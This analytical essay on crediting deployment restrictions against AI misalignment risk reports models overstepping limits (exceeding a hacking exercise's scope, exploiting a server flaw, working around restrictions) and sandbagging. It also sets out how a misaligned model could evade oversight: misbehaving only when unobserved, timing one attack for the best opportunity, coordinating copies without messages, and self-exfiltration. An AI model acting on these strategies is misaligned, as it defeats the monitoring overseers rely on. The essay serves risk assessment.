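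Copies of a model can act differently because they work on different tasks and because models usually pick their words with some randomness, so even the same instruction can lead to different actions. Type B allows for this variation, since every copy has the flaw but it causes harm in only one task out of 1,000. The copies share a tendency to fail, but an engineer who recorded every failure in one release of a type B model would see them scattered at random among the tasks, just as independent failures would be. The link becomes visible only when someone compares models with different tendencies.

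rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) recounts that in AISI's hacking exercise, models acted against real targets in ten of 122 runs, and 17 of the 19 actions came from Claude Mythos 5. If every run had had the same independent chance of failure, the failures would probably have been spread more evenly across the models. The numbers are small and come from one exercise, but they are consistent with a flaw specific to one model.

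Copies can also influence one another while they work, which links their failures even further.

### How Anthropic divides the risk

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report treats whether a flaw exists and how much harm it would do as separate questions. Zvi Mowshowitz's long commentary on the report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, sets out the definitions. Misalignment is "known" if there is reason to think it likely exists. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it would appear over a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it. It is "context-dependent" if it needs conditions narrow enough for the testers to miss. For the two unknown kinds, Anthropic considers only severe cases, meaning those that could contribute to one of its eight pathways to catastrophe.

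Anthropic then writes the risk of each kind as a product of three factors and adds up the results:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of the harm left unmitigated

The table gives its judgments.

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's judgment | Would safeguards limit the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
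| Unknown, context-dependent | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

None of the three factors is a count of uses, so an analyst who wants to credit a restriction has to decide which factor it changes. Restricting an existing model, for example by keeping it inside the company, can't change the first factor, because training has already either produced the flaw or not. The restriction has to reduce the expected harm or the fraction left unmitigated.

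For known misalignment, the developer may have measured how often the model misbehaves. The more precisely the developer knows p, the closer the case comes to the independent formula. If the failure is both rare and well measured, a limit on use deserves nearly proportional credit, as in type A. Unknown pervasive misalignment is the clearest example of type B, because a flaw that appears over a broad range of inputs would occur many times even under a tight cap. Context-dependent misalignment could be closer to either type, depending on how often the triggering situation comes up. If it comes up once in ten million tasks, a cut to 100,000 tasks lowers the risk almost in proportion. If it comes up every day, the cut does little unless it happens to remove that situation.

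Anthropic's reaction to recent incidents implies that it regards failures as at least partly shared across uses. When it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributed the recent rise in its misalignment rating to uncertainty created by incidents in cybersecurity tests. A few bad runs in hacking exercises are a reason to worry about a model's work elsewhere only if the same tendency could be present in both. A developer that reasons this way can't also treat each task as an independent risk and claim full credit for reducing use.

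Mowshowitz is not convinced that the division is useful. The sum and the product are true by definition, and he calls them an "accounting identity" that helps only if someone can measure the parts. This is a fair objection to the totals, but it applies less to a credit, because the unchanged factors cancel.

Mowshowitz's objection to the safeguards in the pervasive case is more damaging. If pervasive misalignment exists and remains unknown, the company's tests and monitoring have already missed it, so the same safeguards are unlikely to limit the harm. The third factor in the formula therefore depends on the first. Suppose monitoring stops 90% of the harm from ordinary failures, and there is a 1% chance of a hidden pervasive flaw. Multiplying the 1% by the remaining 10% gives an expected harm equal to a 0.1% chance of the full harm. But if monitoring would stop only 20% of the harm from a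 flaw that had already escaped every test, the correct figure is 0.8%. Mowshowitz acknowledges that Anthropic's cautious "somewhat likely" allows for part of this.

The argument's own claims can also fail together, because much of the argument depends on the claim that current models lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Mowshowitz, who thinks this claim is probably true for now, notes that Anthropic admits many of its other claims would fail if this one did. An analyst who multiplied the claims' separate chances of error as if they were independent would underestimate the risk, for the same reason as the engineer with two pumps.

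Safeguards can also have faults that are shared across uses. The same risk report disclosed a gap in a classifier, a program that screens a model's inputs or outputs, in this case for content about chemical and biological weapons. According to rud.is, the gap had lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed it. While such a gap exists, every use that falls within it goes unscreened.

### When the trigger is the belief that nobody is watching

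Mowshowitz's main objection is to the line between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment. He writes that the triggering context could be that "you are confident you are not in training and not in an eval" (an evaluation, or test). Testers would never see such a flaw, so it would count as context-dependent. But it would be pervasive in real use, because most real work takes place outside training and testing.

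For type B, suppose the developer runs 10,000 test tasks and sees no harmful failure. If the flaw fires in one task out of 1,000 whether or not the model is being tested, the chance of seeing no failures is only about 1 in 22,000, so the probability that the flaw exists drops from 1% to less than one in a million. If the flaw never fires when the model thinks it is in a test, the tests will show no failures whether or not the flaw exists, so the probability stays at 1% and the risk is unchanged.

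Anthropic has relied on this kind of evidence. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic concluded in April 2026 that its Mythos Preview model had no unknown propensities that would raise alignment risk. Part of its reasoning was that its assessment would probably have caught a coherently misaligned model, meaning one that pursued a goal of its own. That is less reassuring if the model behaved differently in the assessment than it would elsewhere.

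Tests can miss the cues that trigger misbehavior. Zershaaneh Qureshi describes research in which a model could pass standard safety evaluations and still misbehave when a particular cue appeared, in one case a mention of the sea. Testers had no reason to try that cue. A trigger that depends on whether the model believes it is being watched is even harder to test for, because the test itself may change that belief.

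An incident involving Mythos 5 is evidence on the other side. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in a letter to the company from US Rep. Casar's office, the model recognized that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation" and published it. This is nearly the reverse of the trigger that Mowshowitz fears. A model that behaves worse when it believes it is being tested will look worse in tests than in ordinary work, so testers have a good chance of catching it if they read the results. Anthropic says the earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months.

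Anthropic also monitors real use inside the company, which could reveal a flaw that tests miss. But Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has said a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of what goes unmonitored, and that there are simple ways to switch the monitoring off. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 and its unreleased Model 2 to guess the most important weaknesses, neither named these. That is mildly reassuring, although a model that intended to use a weakness would have a reason not to mention it.

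The objection does not show that current models have such a flaw, and Mowshowitz himself thinks the expected catastrophic harm from context-dependent misalignment is probably low for now. But it undermines the assumption that a "context-dependent" flaw will rarely fire. An analyst should estimate how often the trigger would occur in the deployment, rather than infer from clean tests that it is rare. If the trigger is a lack of observation and a tenth of the restricted agent's tasks go unmonitored, the agent still has 10,000 unmonitored tasks a year. A flaw that fires in one of every 1,000 of them would fire about ten times a year, and the credit would remain 1. Monitoring those tasks would reduce the risk more than further cutting their number, if the model then believed it was being watched.

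Mowshowitz suggests another possible context, in which the model has enough leverage to gain a lot by acting. Neither formula covers that case, because the chance of failure would then depend on how good the opportunity is, and a model could pass up thousands of poor opportunities while waiting for a good one.

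## Failures that a model times for the best opportunity

A strategically timed failure is a harmful act that a model puts off until it judges the opportunity good enough. A dishonest bookkeeper might likewise handle thousands of small payments correctly and steal only when a very large transfer comes through. Halving the number of payments would do little to protect the employer if one large transfer remained.

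A few well-chosen acts can be enough for some pathways to catastrophe. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, gives the example of a model that tampers with a small number of important safety experiments so that researchers draw the wrong conclusions. In another pathway, a model starts a copy of itself on the company's computers outside the usual safeguards, and a single success could have serious consequences.

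### A threshold for acting

Suppose that each task offers a misaligned model an opportunity of some value. The model acts the first time this value exceeds a threshold T and behaves well on every other task. Let q be the share of tasks above the threshold, and let f be the probability that training has produced such a model at all. If good opportunities turn up at random, the chance of a harmful act in N tasks is

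R = f × [1 − (1 − q)^N] ≈ f × (1 − e^(−qN))

This is the formula for a shared fault such as type B, with the expected number of firings replaced by qN, the expected number of good opportunities. If a year of restricted use still contains several good opportunities, the restriction barely reduces the risk.

In practice, however, a type B flaw is easier to detect. It shows up on ordinary tasks, so a long enough trial will reveal it, whereas a waiting model may show no precursors (harmless or recoverable failures that would reveal the fault) because it behaves well on all tasks below its threshold.

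Type C in the illustrative case is a model that waits for a good enough opportunity, which comes up once per 50,000 tasks on average. There is a 0.5% chance that training has produced such a model.

| Tasks a year | Expected good opportunities | Chance of at least one | Risk from type C | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 20 | nearly 100% | 0.50% | 1 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 86% | 0.43% | 1.2 |
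| 10,000 | 0.2 | 18% | 0.091% | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 2.0% | 0.0099% | 50 |

The restrictions cut use tenfold, to 100,000 tasks, but lower the risk only from 0.50% to 0.43%.

Even this small credit depends on the assumption that the restrictions remove good opportunities in the same proportion as tasks. If all 20 good opportunities are among the 1,000 high-stakes tasks that the restrictions leave in place, the credit is 1.

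The table also assumes that the model is misaligned whenever a good opportunity arrives. Anthropic points out that a model whose misalignment has a narrow trigger may miss the best opportunities. If the trigger were present in a random tenth of tasks, the model could act on average on only 2 of the 20 opportunities at full use, and on 0.2 under the restrictions. The risk would then fall from 0.43% to 0.09%, for a credit of 4.8. But Anthropic also sees some reason to expect that the situations that prompt a harmful act will be good opportunities for it, in which case the trigger would not be random.

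### When waiting pays

In *The rational timing of surprise*, Axelrod (1979) studied when a government should risk a means of surprise and when it should save it for a more important event, a choice similar to the model's. He inferred that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting their opponents when the stakes become large. A developer could make the same mistake by predicting a model's behavior on critical tasks from its record on minor ones.

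Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the idea to an attacker who knows of a hidden weakness in a target's computers. Using the weakness now may expose it, but the target may also find and fix it while the attacker waits. Persistence, P, is the probability that an unused weakness still works in the next period, and stealth, S, is the probability that a used one does. If s is the current stakes, G(T) the average gain when the stakes reach the threshold T, and w the present value of a dollar one period from now, the weakness is worth

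V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

The attacker's best threshold is the T that makes V largest. In Axelrod and Iliev's example, the roll of a die sets each year's stakes, w is 0.9 and stealth is half of persistence. The attacker should act on any roll if persistence is 10%, but wait for a 4 or higher if it is 100%. That threshold rises from 4 to 5 if the payoffs double with each number on the die, from 1 up to 32.

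Persistence is the chance that an AI model keeps its access if it behaves well, and stealth is the chance that it keeps its access after a harmful act. Better detection lowers stealth, which makes waiting for a better opportunity more attractive. A developer that improves its monitoring may therefore face fewer but higher-stakes attempts. When a developer replaces its models frequently, persistence falls, which favors acting early on smaller opportunities, when the developer has a better chance of undoing the damage.

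These conclusions assume an attacker that knows how the stakes vary and calculates well. An AI model might do neither.

### Harm that grows with the best opportunity

Type C treats every act above the threshold as equally harmful. Suppose instead that the model takes the best opportunity of the year, whatever its value, and that the harm is proportional to that value. The credit then depends on how the largest of N values changes with N.

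Opportunity values may well have a heavy tail, with a few far larger than the rest. If the tail exponent is 2, the share of tasks with a value above v is 1/v². Among N tasks, the expected number above v is N/v², which equals one when v is √N. The best opportunity among 1,000,000 tasks therefore has a value of about 1,000, and the best among 100,000 has a value of about 316. A tenfold cut in use lowers the best opportunity's value, and with it the harm, by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

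For a tail exponent α, the credit for a tenfold cut in opportunities is 10^(1/α), which is 10 if α is 1 and only 1.8 if α is 4. If the values have an exponential distribution, whose tail is thinner still, the credit for a cut from a million opportunities to 100,000 is about 1.2, because the best of 100,000 is nearly as good as the best of a million. Without data on the tail, an analyst should report a range of credits.

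The year's best opportunity can't be identified until the year is over, but the credit barely changes even if a model has to accept or reject each opportunity as it comes. With an exponent of 2, a model given N and the distribution can get about 80% of the expected best value on average. This percentage is about the same at both levels of use, so the credit is still 3.2.

An analyst should not multiply the credits of 1.2 and 3.2, because they rest on different assumptions about the model. The first applies if the model has a fixed threshold, and the second applies if it settles for the best opportunity it can get. On the scale with exponent 2, type C's threshold of one task in 50,000 is a value of about 224. The typical best opportunity in 100,000 tasks is 316, which is above the threshold. In 10,000 tasks it is 100, so a model with that threshold would usually wait all year.

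There is some evidence that extremes in the use of AI models follow regular patterns. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tries to predict, from a much smaller test, the highest probability that any one of many thousands of queries will make a model produce a harmful answer. The method converts each query's probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the highest score by the same amount.

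Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time.

These results support using the mathematics of extremes, but they don't supply a tail exponent for type C, because they measure how likely a query is to cause harm, not how much harm would follow. The method also assumes that test queries resemble real ones, so it would fail for a model that behaves well in tests and waits for a real opportunity.

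### Can a model attack exactly once?

A model that times an attack well may still be caught if it attacks more than once. Anthropic argues that Mythos Preview would probably attack several times if it attacked at all, giving monitoring several chances to catch it. Footnote 13 gives the mathematical support.

Suppose a model has n good opportunities and attacks on each one independently with probability p. The chance of exactly one attack is

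np(1 − p)^(n−1)

The derivative of this expression with respect to p is n(1 − p)^(n−2)(1 − np), which is zero at p = 1/n. This is therefore the best attack rate for a model that wants to attack exactly once. Substituting it gives a chance of exactly one attack of (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), so the chance that the model attacks either never or at least twice is

1 − (1 − 1/n)^(n−1)

This is 50% for two opportunities, 56% for three and 61% for ten, and it approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as n grows. The footnote omits the leading "1 −" from the formula, but its percentages are correct.

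A model can't reliably attack exactly once if its decisions are independent, even if it attacks at the best possible rate. Anthropic says a real model would probably miss that rate, which makes exactly one attack even less likely.

But the 63% does not show that a model that attacks once will probably attack again, because it combines the chance of no attack with the chance of two or more. For large n, the chances are 37% for no attack, 37% for exactly one and 26% for two or more. So if the model attacks at all, the chance that it attacks more than once is only 42%.

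More generally, if the expected number of attacks is m, a model that attacks at least once has a 1 − m/(e^m − 1) chance of attacking again. This chance exceeds 50% only when m is above about 1.26. Removing opportunities lowers m. If m drops from 10 to 1, the chance of repeated attacks drops from over 99.9% to 42%. A developer that takes credit for removing opportunities should therefore take less credit for catching repeated attempts.

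Repeated attacks also make detection more likely only if monitoring has a fresh chance of catching each one. If monitoring has an independent 70% chance of catching each attack, it has a 91% chance of catching at least one of two. But if all its misses come from the same weakness, a second attack of the same kind doesn't raise the chance of detection. Anthropic also excludes sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly, from its conclusion, and treats the argument mainly as a defense against damage that the company can reverse.

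Anthropic's August 2026 report makes a similar argument. Mowshowitz is skeptical, partly because signs of dangerous misalignment might resemble the milder misconduct that Anthropic already detects and tolerates.

The argument fails completely if every instance follows the same rule for selecting one occasion. Suppose ten dinner guests each have a one-in-ten chance of deciding, at random, to give a toast. Often nobody speaks, or several people do. If they all follow the rule that the oldest guest speaks, there is exactly one toast, and the guests don't need to discuss it.

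Copies of a model have the same weights, so they could share such a rule without exchanging messages. If the rule picks one of n occasions, each occasion still has a 1/n chance of being chosen, but the chance of exactly one attack rises from about 37% to 100%.

A shared rule works only if everyone following it has the information it depends on, though. The guests have to know who is oldest, and an instance working on one task usually can't see the others. Setting a threshold so high that only one opportunity a year is expected to exceed it would not solve the problem, because the actual number would vary from year to year. If the model attacked every time an opportunity exceeded the threshold, there would still be a 63% chance that in a given year it attacked either never or at least twice. To coordinate, the instances would need to recognize a unique event or learn that another instance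 had already acted. The footnote's argument is therefore stronger for a developer that can show its instances have no such information.

### What a restriction can still achieve

A restriction can reduce the risk from a waiting model by removing opportunities, lowering their value or delaying the first good one.

Removing opportunities at random lowers the risk much only when few good ones remain. In type C, the tenfold cut to 100,000 tasks lowers the risk by a factor of 1.2, but the next tenfold cut, to 10,000 tasks, lowers it by a factor of 4.8.

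Lowering the value of the best opportunities can reduce risk more than dropping tasks at random, while affecting far fewer tasks. With a tail exponent of 2, only about 100 of the 1,000,000 tasks have a value above 100. If the developer removed those 100 tasks, or made them less dangerous by limiting the model's tools, the best remaining opportunity would be worth about 100 instead of 1,000. This would earn a credit of 10, compared with 3.2 for dropping 900,000 tasks at random. A type C model with its threshold at 224 would never act. Identifying the right 100 tasks is difficult, because the developer may not rank opportunities the same way the model does.

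Restrictions can also help by delaying a model's first good opportunity until after the model is retired. At 1,000,000 tasks a year, type C's first good opportunity comes after 18 days on average, or after six months under the restrictions. If the developer retires the model after three months, the risk is 0.20% with the restrictions and still 0.50% without them, for a credit of 2.5. Retiring the model achieves nothing if its replacement has the same flaw.

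But a patient model can wait until the developer lifts the limits. If the developer returns to 1,000,000 tasks in the second year, the model gets 20 good opportunities that year, and the total risk over two years is 0.50% with or without the first year's limits. A model that expected the limits to be temporary might raise its threshold and pass up the two good opportunities in the first year. The developer would then see a year of good behavior and might take it as a reason to loosen the limits.

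Waiting is also risky for the model, because the developer may retrain or replace it before it acts. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, its persistence is low, so it should act sooner and accept lower stakes. Yet Mowshowitz observes that people who have only one chance often hold back until they are "about to lose the option to wait". A model that learns it will soon be retired might act for the same reason.

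The objection applies most strongly to a developer that restricts a model for a year and learns nothing in that time. A delay is worth more if the developer uses it to improve its tests or its ability to undo damage. Either way, a developer that claims credit for a restriction should state the period the credit covers, since a restriction can lower this year's risk without lowering the total risk.

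### Do current models time their misconduct?

Most of the misconduct that developers have reported does not seem to have been timed for a rare opportunity. Mythos 5, for example, repeatedly went beyond the scope of AISI's hacking exercise without waiting for one. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview sometimes broke rules, usually openly, to get past an obstacle in its assigned task. Anthropic's automated monitoring found dishonesty about such actions, or attempts to make them harder to notice, in fewer than two completions (model outputs) per million. These figures are weak evidence against type C, because a model waiting for its best opportunity would have produced nothing to find.

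Anthropic therefore also relies on tests of whether Mythos Preview has the abilities that well-timed, covert misconduct would require. In one, SHADE-Arena, a model must carry out a secret side task without being noticed. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of runs with long written reasoning, where earlier models almost never succeeded. In another test, an investigating program tried to extract a password over long conversations, and none of the recent models could reliably keep it secret.

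Another experiment was closer to the choice facing a model that waits for its best opportunity. Anthropic told Mythos Preview to attempt a side task only if it was confident of going unnoticed. With the most effective wording, the model attempted only one of the SHADE-Arena tasks and succeeded in about 35% of its attempts, far above its usual rate. On a second set of tasks, the same instruction made the model attempt fewer tasks but lowered its success rate on those it attempted. Anthropic concluded that the first result might be a coincidence, or that SHADE-Arena might make it easier for a model to judge its chances.

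Anthropic also asked models to perform a harmless action at a specified low rate, since a model that misbehaves very rarely could escape notice in tests. Two older models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, managed this when the instructions contained an obvious source of random numbers. Mythos Preview did worse, and without such a source every model stopped performing the action entirely. This suggests that current models would struggle to attack at a chosen random rate, as in footnote 13. It is weaker evidence about a threshold rule, which doesn't need random numbers.

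Anthropic concluded from these tests that Mythos Preview probably can't reliably recognize good opportunities for covert action. It acknowledged that the tests don't closely match the pathways to catastrophe. A secret placed in the model's instructions may also be harder to keep than a hidden goal would be. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had deliberately done badly. In one transcript from a separate test, Mythos Preview chose a lower-scoring answer to look less suspicious.

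Developers can train a model whose misconduct depends on timing. As an exercise, Anthropic trained one to add flaws to code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The company's alignment audit failed to detect this, although audits had caught the misaligned models in all three earlier exercises. Monitoring detected the harmful behavior once it occurred. The exercise shows that passing an audit doesn't rule out delayed misconduct, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such misconduct.

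Anthropic made a similar argument about the covert abilities of Mythos 5 and Model 2 in August 2026, again citing their weakness at selective action. Mowshowitz repeats his concern that a model may recognize tests. He also expects timed misconduct to begin suddenly, because a model that understands the consequences of being caught may hold back long after it becomes able to act, and start only when it judges that an attempt could succeed. If he is right, a long record without timed misconduct is a poor guide to how the next model will behave, and the analyst should make a new estimate of the 0.5% in type C for each model.

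## Crediting internal-only use and limited release

A model can't do harm in a setting it never enters, however long it waits for an opportunity. A developer that limits a new model to internal use or a few customers keeps it out of some settings entirely and leaves its access to others unchanged. To credit that decision, an analyst has to identify which pathways to catastrophe depend on the excluded settings, which a count of users or tasks doesn't show.

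### Sorting the pathways

The analyst starts with a list of pathways and decides whether the restriction removes each one, shrinks it, leaves it unchanged or makes it worse. Only removing or shrinking a pathway earns credit, and any worsening counts against the total.

Anthropic's February 2026 report lists eight risk pathways, six through the developer itself and two through other organizations. The table sorts them by how each of two restrictions affects them. These classifications are based on where each pathway runs, and a particular company's arrangements could change some of them.

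| Pathway | Internal-only use | Release to a few customers |
|---|---|---|
| Broad sandbagging on safety research | Leaves alone | Leaves alone |
| Targeted undermining of safety research | Leaves alone | Leaves alone |
| Hidden flaws in code that help future misaligned models | Leaves alone | Leaves alone |
| Poisoned training data for future models | Shrinks slightly | Shrinks slightly |
| Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation | Leaves alone, or shrinks slightly | Leaves alone, or shrinks slightly |
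| Persistent rogue deployment inside the company | Leaves alone | Leaves alone |
| Undermining research at other AI developers | Removes | Removes, unless such a developer is a customer |
| Undermining decisions in major governments | Removes | Removes, unless a government is a customer |

The safety research and code that matter most here are the developer's own, so denying outsiders access to a model does not reduce the risk from pathways that involve that research or code.

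Keeping a model from the public should earn only a small credit for limiting its influence on the training data of later models. Once the public can use a model, its writing spreads across the web, where developers collect training data. Withholding the model prevents this. But Anthropic also has its models generate data inside the company, which would give a misaligned model a much more direct influence on its successors.

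In self-exfiltration, a model copies its own weights to outside computers and runs there without supervision. An unreleased model's weights may sit in fewer data centers, which would reduce this risk a little. But the agents closest to the weights are the ones working on the developer's own systems, and internal-only use doesn't stop that work.

The two outside pathways involve a model that works as a trusted assistant in a rival AI company or a government, where it might, for example, give officials slanted advice. It can't do that in an organization where nobody has access to it.

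A model restricted to internal use can still reach other organizations over the internet. In October 2026 Anthropic described unintended actions by Claude during tests and internal use, some of which involved websites run by federal, state and local agencies in the United States. In one group of cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In another, it worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact, and they are much less serious than steering a government's decisions. But an analyst who marks a pathway through outside organizations as removed should still count a small part of its risk, in case the model gains access without permission.

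### How internal use can make a pathway worse

No entry in the table is "worsens", because withholding a model from outsiders does not in itself make its internal use more dangerous. But a developer with no customers to serve with its best model may give the model more work on its own research, which increases exposure on all six inside pathways.

Safeguards may also be weaker for a developer's own staff than for its customers. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports a warning from Alan Chan and Sam Manning, AI research fellows who have written with leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". If a developer builds a filter for its public product but leaves it off for its own engineers, the chance of harm per task is higher inside the company than outside. The analyst then can't assume that p, the chance of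 failure, stays the same when work moves from customers to staff.

Staff also work with versions of a model that customers never see. According to *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis from the Institute for Security and Technology, Anthropic reported that nearly all the severe incidents with Mythos Preview involved earlier internal versions. Anthropic called the final version "greatly improved", though not free of reckless or deceptive behavior. It also introduced a 24-hour review of a model's alignment before using the model more widely as an agent inside the company. A day is enough to catch conspicuous misconduct, but probably not a flaw that ordinary tests don't trigger.

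### From marks to a number

To turn the marks into a credit, the analyst gives each pathway a weight w, its share of the expected harm without the restriction, and a ratio r, the harm from that pathway with the restriction divided by the harm without it. A removed pathway has a ratio of 0, an untouched one has a ratio of 1, and a worsened one has a ratio above 1. Then

credit = 1 / (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₈r₈)

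In the illustrative case, suppose that the 1,000 high-stakes tasks all take place inside the developer and account for 90% of the expected catastrophic harm, and that use by other organizations accounts for the other 10%. If the developer ends all outside use, the credit is 1/0.9, or 1.11. If it cuts outside use tenfold and the harm there falls in proportion, the credit is 1/0.91, or 1.10. Both are far below the tenfold credit that counting tasks would give.

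The share of harm that comes from inside the developer limits the credit for an internal-only rule. Even with perfect enforcement, the credit can't exceed 2 if half the harm comes from inside, and it can reach 10 only if the inside share is 10% or less. The restriction can also raise the risk estimate. Suppose the inside share is 90%, and the developer responds to the restriction by giving the agent 20% more high-stakes work, with a proportional rise in harm. Harm from inside then grows to 108% of the original total, and the credit is 0.93.

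Removing a pathway eliminates its risk whether or not failures are independent, which is a great advantage over shrinking it. A tenfold cut in outside use would leave the risk from a shared flaw like type B unchanged, so the ratio for that pathway would stay at 1. Ending outside use brings the ratio to 0 for types A, B and C. A developer that cuts its outside customers from fifty to five may therefore earn no credit for this pathway until it drops the remaining five, when it earns full credit.

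The weights can overstate the credit when a model can choose between pathways. Suppose type C, the model that waits, meets 20 good opportunities in an unrestricted year, 18 of them in outside organizations. Those organizations would account for 90% of the type C risk, so the formula would give a credit of 10 for excluding them. But two good opportunities would remain inside, as many as after the tenfold cut in tasks, and the model would take one of those instead. The true credit is therefore again only 1.2. For timed failures, the analyst should recompute the risk from the opportunities that remain instead of subtracting the share removed.

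The credit also depends on what would have happened without the restriction. Axios quotes Anthropic as saying that Model 2 is one of many exploratory model versions it trains but does not intend to release. If Anthropic was never going to release Model 2, keeping it internal does not reduce the risk. The analyst should estimate the risk from its internal use and apply a credit of 1.

A lower risk from one developer's model also doesn't mean an equally large fall in the world's risk. Anthropic's February report distinguishes between the risk its systems add on top of the risk from other developers' systems and the risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. A government that can't get one company's model may use a rival's, in which case the risk pathway through that government remains, but with a different model.

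### How developers have argued

Anthropic's 2025 pilot report dealt with Claude Opus 4, which was publicly available, so there was no limit on release to credit as a reduction in risk. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that the argument covered both internal and external use of Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1, and that Anthropic put the risk at "very low but not negligible".

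The February 2026 report gave the same rating to Claude Opus 4.6, also a public model and at the time the main one used inside Anthropic. The company expected substantial use by the general public, major governments and large technology companies, including some other frontier AI developers, so the analysis had to keep both outside pathways. Anthropic acknowledged that it knew less about how these outsiders would use the model than about its own use.

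Two months later, Anthropic dropped both pathways from its assessment. It had released Mythos Preview first to its own staff and then to a small set of outside customers, with no general release. In its update, Anthropic argues that this lowers the risk from outside use enough to justify leaving the pathways out. In the table's terms, the company claimed full removal for a restriction that still gave some outside customers access.

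That is defensible if none of those customers is a government or a rival AI developer, and most companies are neither. A model can subvert a government's decisions or a rival's research only if it is used there. A reviewer should ask for the customer list, because even one ministry or rival laboratory on it would reopen one of the two pathways.

Anthropic claimed much less for the six inside pathways. Its staff used Mythos Preview widely in research, model training, security and the safeguards for released models, sometimes with little human interaction. The model had limited affordances, meaning the resources and channels it could act through. For instance, it had no permission to manage access controls, which determine who can reach which systems. But it could perform most of the actions in the pathways, and Anthropic wrote that it could not rely solely on limited affordances to rule out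 any pathway.

The overall risk rating for Mythos Preview was very low, "but higher than for previous models". Anthropic described the model as much more capable than earlier ones, better at getting around restrictions and more often used autonomously. Dropping two risk pathways did not offset these changes, as an analyst would expect if most of the risk already came from internal use.

By August 2026 Anthropic had to assess Model 2, which had no outside users, together with Mythos 5. Axios reports that Anthropic used both "heavily" for coding and agentic work, and that Model 2 brought a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks. Anthropic's August report argues that catastrophic harm from external use is unlikely compared with harm from internal use, because outside use is probably smaller in volume and more conservative.

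The same report rates harm from external use as only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated, compared with "likely" for most harm from internal use. This difference raises the credit for holding a model back from external use. Suppose that, before safeguards, external use would cause a tenth as much harm as internal use. It would then make up 9% of the total, and ending it would earn a credit of 1.1. But if safeguards stop 90% of the harm from internal use and only 50% from external use, external use makes up a third of the remaining harm, and ending it earns a credit of 1.5. These percentages are invented, but an analyst who weighted the pathways before allowing for safeguards would also understate the credit with real ones if safeguards were weaker for external use.

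Anthropic expects irreversible harm from internal use to come mainly through self-exfiltration or a rogue deployment. Keeping the model from customers does little or nothing to prevent either.

According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, Google restricted a model for a different reason, to keep it from hackers. In September 2026 it withheld Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being and gave it only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach".

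The argument for vetting users applies to misuse but doesn't carry over to misalignment, because vetting tests whether the user is trustworthy and misalignment is a fault in the model. Even if an honest expert gives Argon hacking tools, it could go beyond its instructions, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's exercise. Restricting a model to security work may even raise the average danger per task, since security tests have produced the worst incidents developers have reported so far. Google also gave the US government early access, so an analyst could not count the pathway through governments as removed without knowing what officials did with the model.

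Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses misuse and loss of control in separate chapters, and it describes the program for trusted users separately from the measures for controlling the model itself. It also finds that AI is automating some components of the company's own research but that humans remain involved. That finding is far more relevant to the six inside pathways than the list of vetted experts is. Anthropic's February report likewise treats human involvement as decisive. According to that report, sabotage would be very unlikely if models could not do complex technical work reliably and people reviewed their work closely, and highly plausible if models routinely did major technical work with very little oversight.

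### The dispute over keeping models inside

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debate over whether developers should ever release their strongest models. The sources said that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Some people want to reserve future models for internal use, and others want the companies to stop training new ones.

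Internal-only use has more in its favor than the small credits above suggest. It removes outside users and the organizations they work for, which helps against flaws that merely reducing use would not address. A developer can also switch off its own agents quickly, whereas customers who have built products on a model may resist losing it. Internal-only use also protects against some pathways that may be missing from the list of eight, although no analyst can say how many. For example, millions of users would put a model into situations that nobody at the company has imagined, and one of those could trigger context-dependent misalignment.

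The main argument against crediting internal-only use is that it keeps the model inside the developer, along with the computers that hold the weights, the code that trains the next model and the research meant to keep that model safe. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) traces the usual emphasis on release to other industries, which crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards before selling them. Those tests make sense because such products mainly endanger consumers, but an AI model may already be at work on the developer's most sensitive systems before it is released.

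Anthropic accepts the point. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," a spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes how it uses models itself. Past incidents also support the point. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety events, including the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Internal-only use is supposed to protect outside organizations such as Hugging Face.

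Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* argues that AI companies should use only publicly released models for their internal research. He calculates that from late February to late September 2026, Anthropic's internal models were on average about five points ahead of its public ones on a capability index. He thinks this gap hides progress from the public and needlessly intensifies the race between developers. He admits that his rule would not be enough to control the pace of development.

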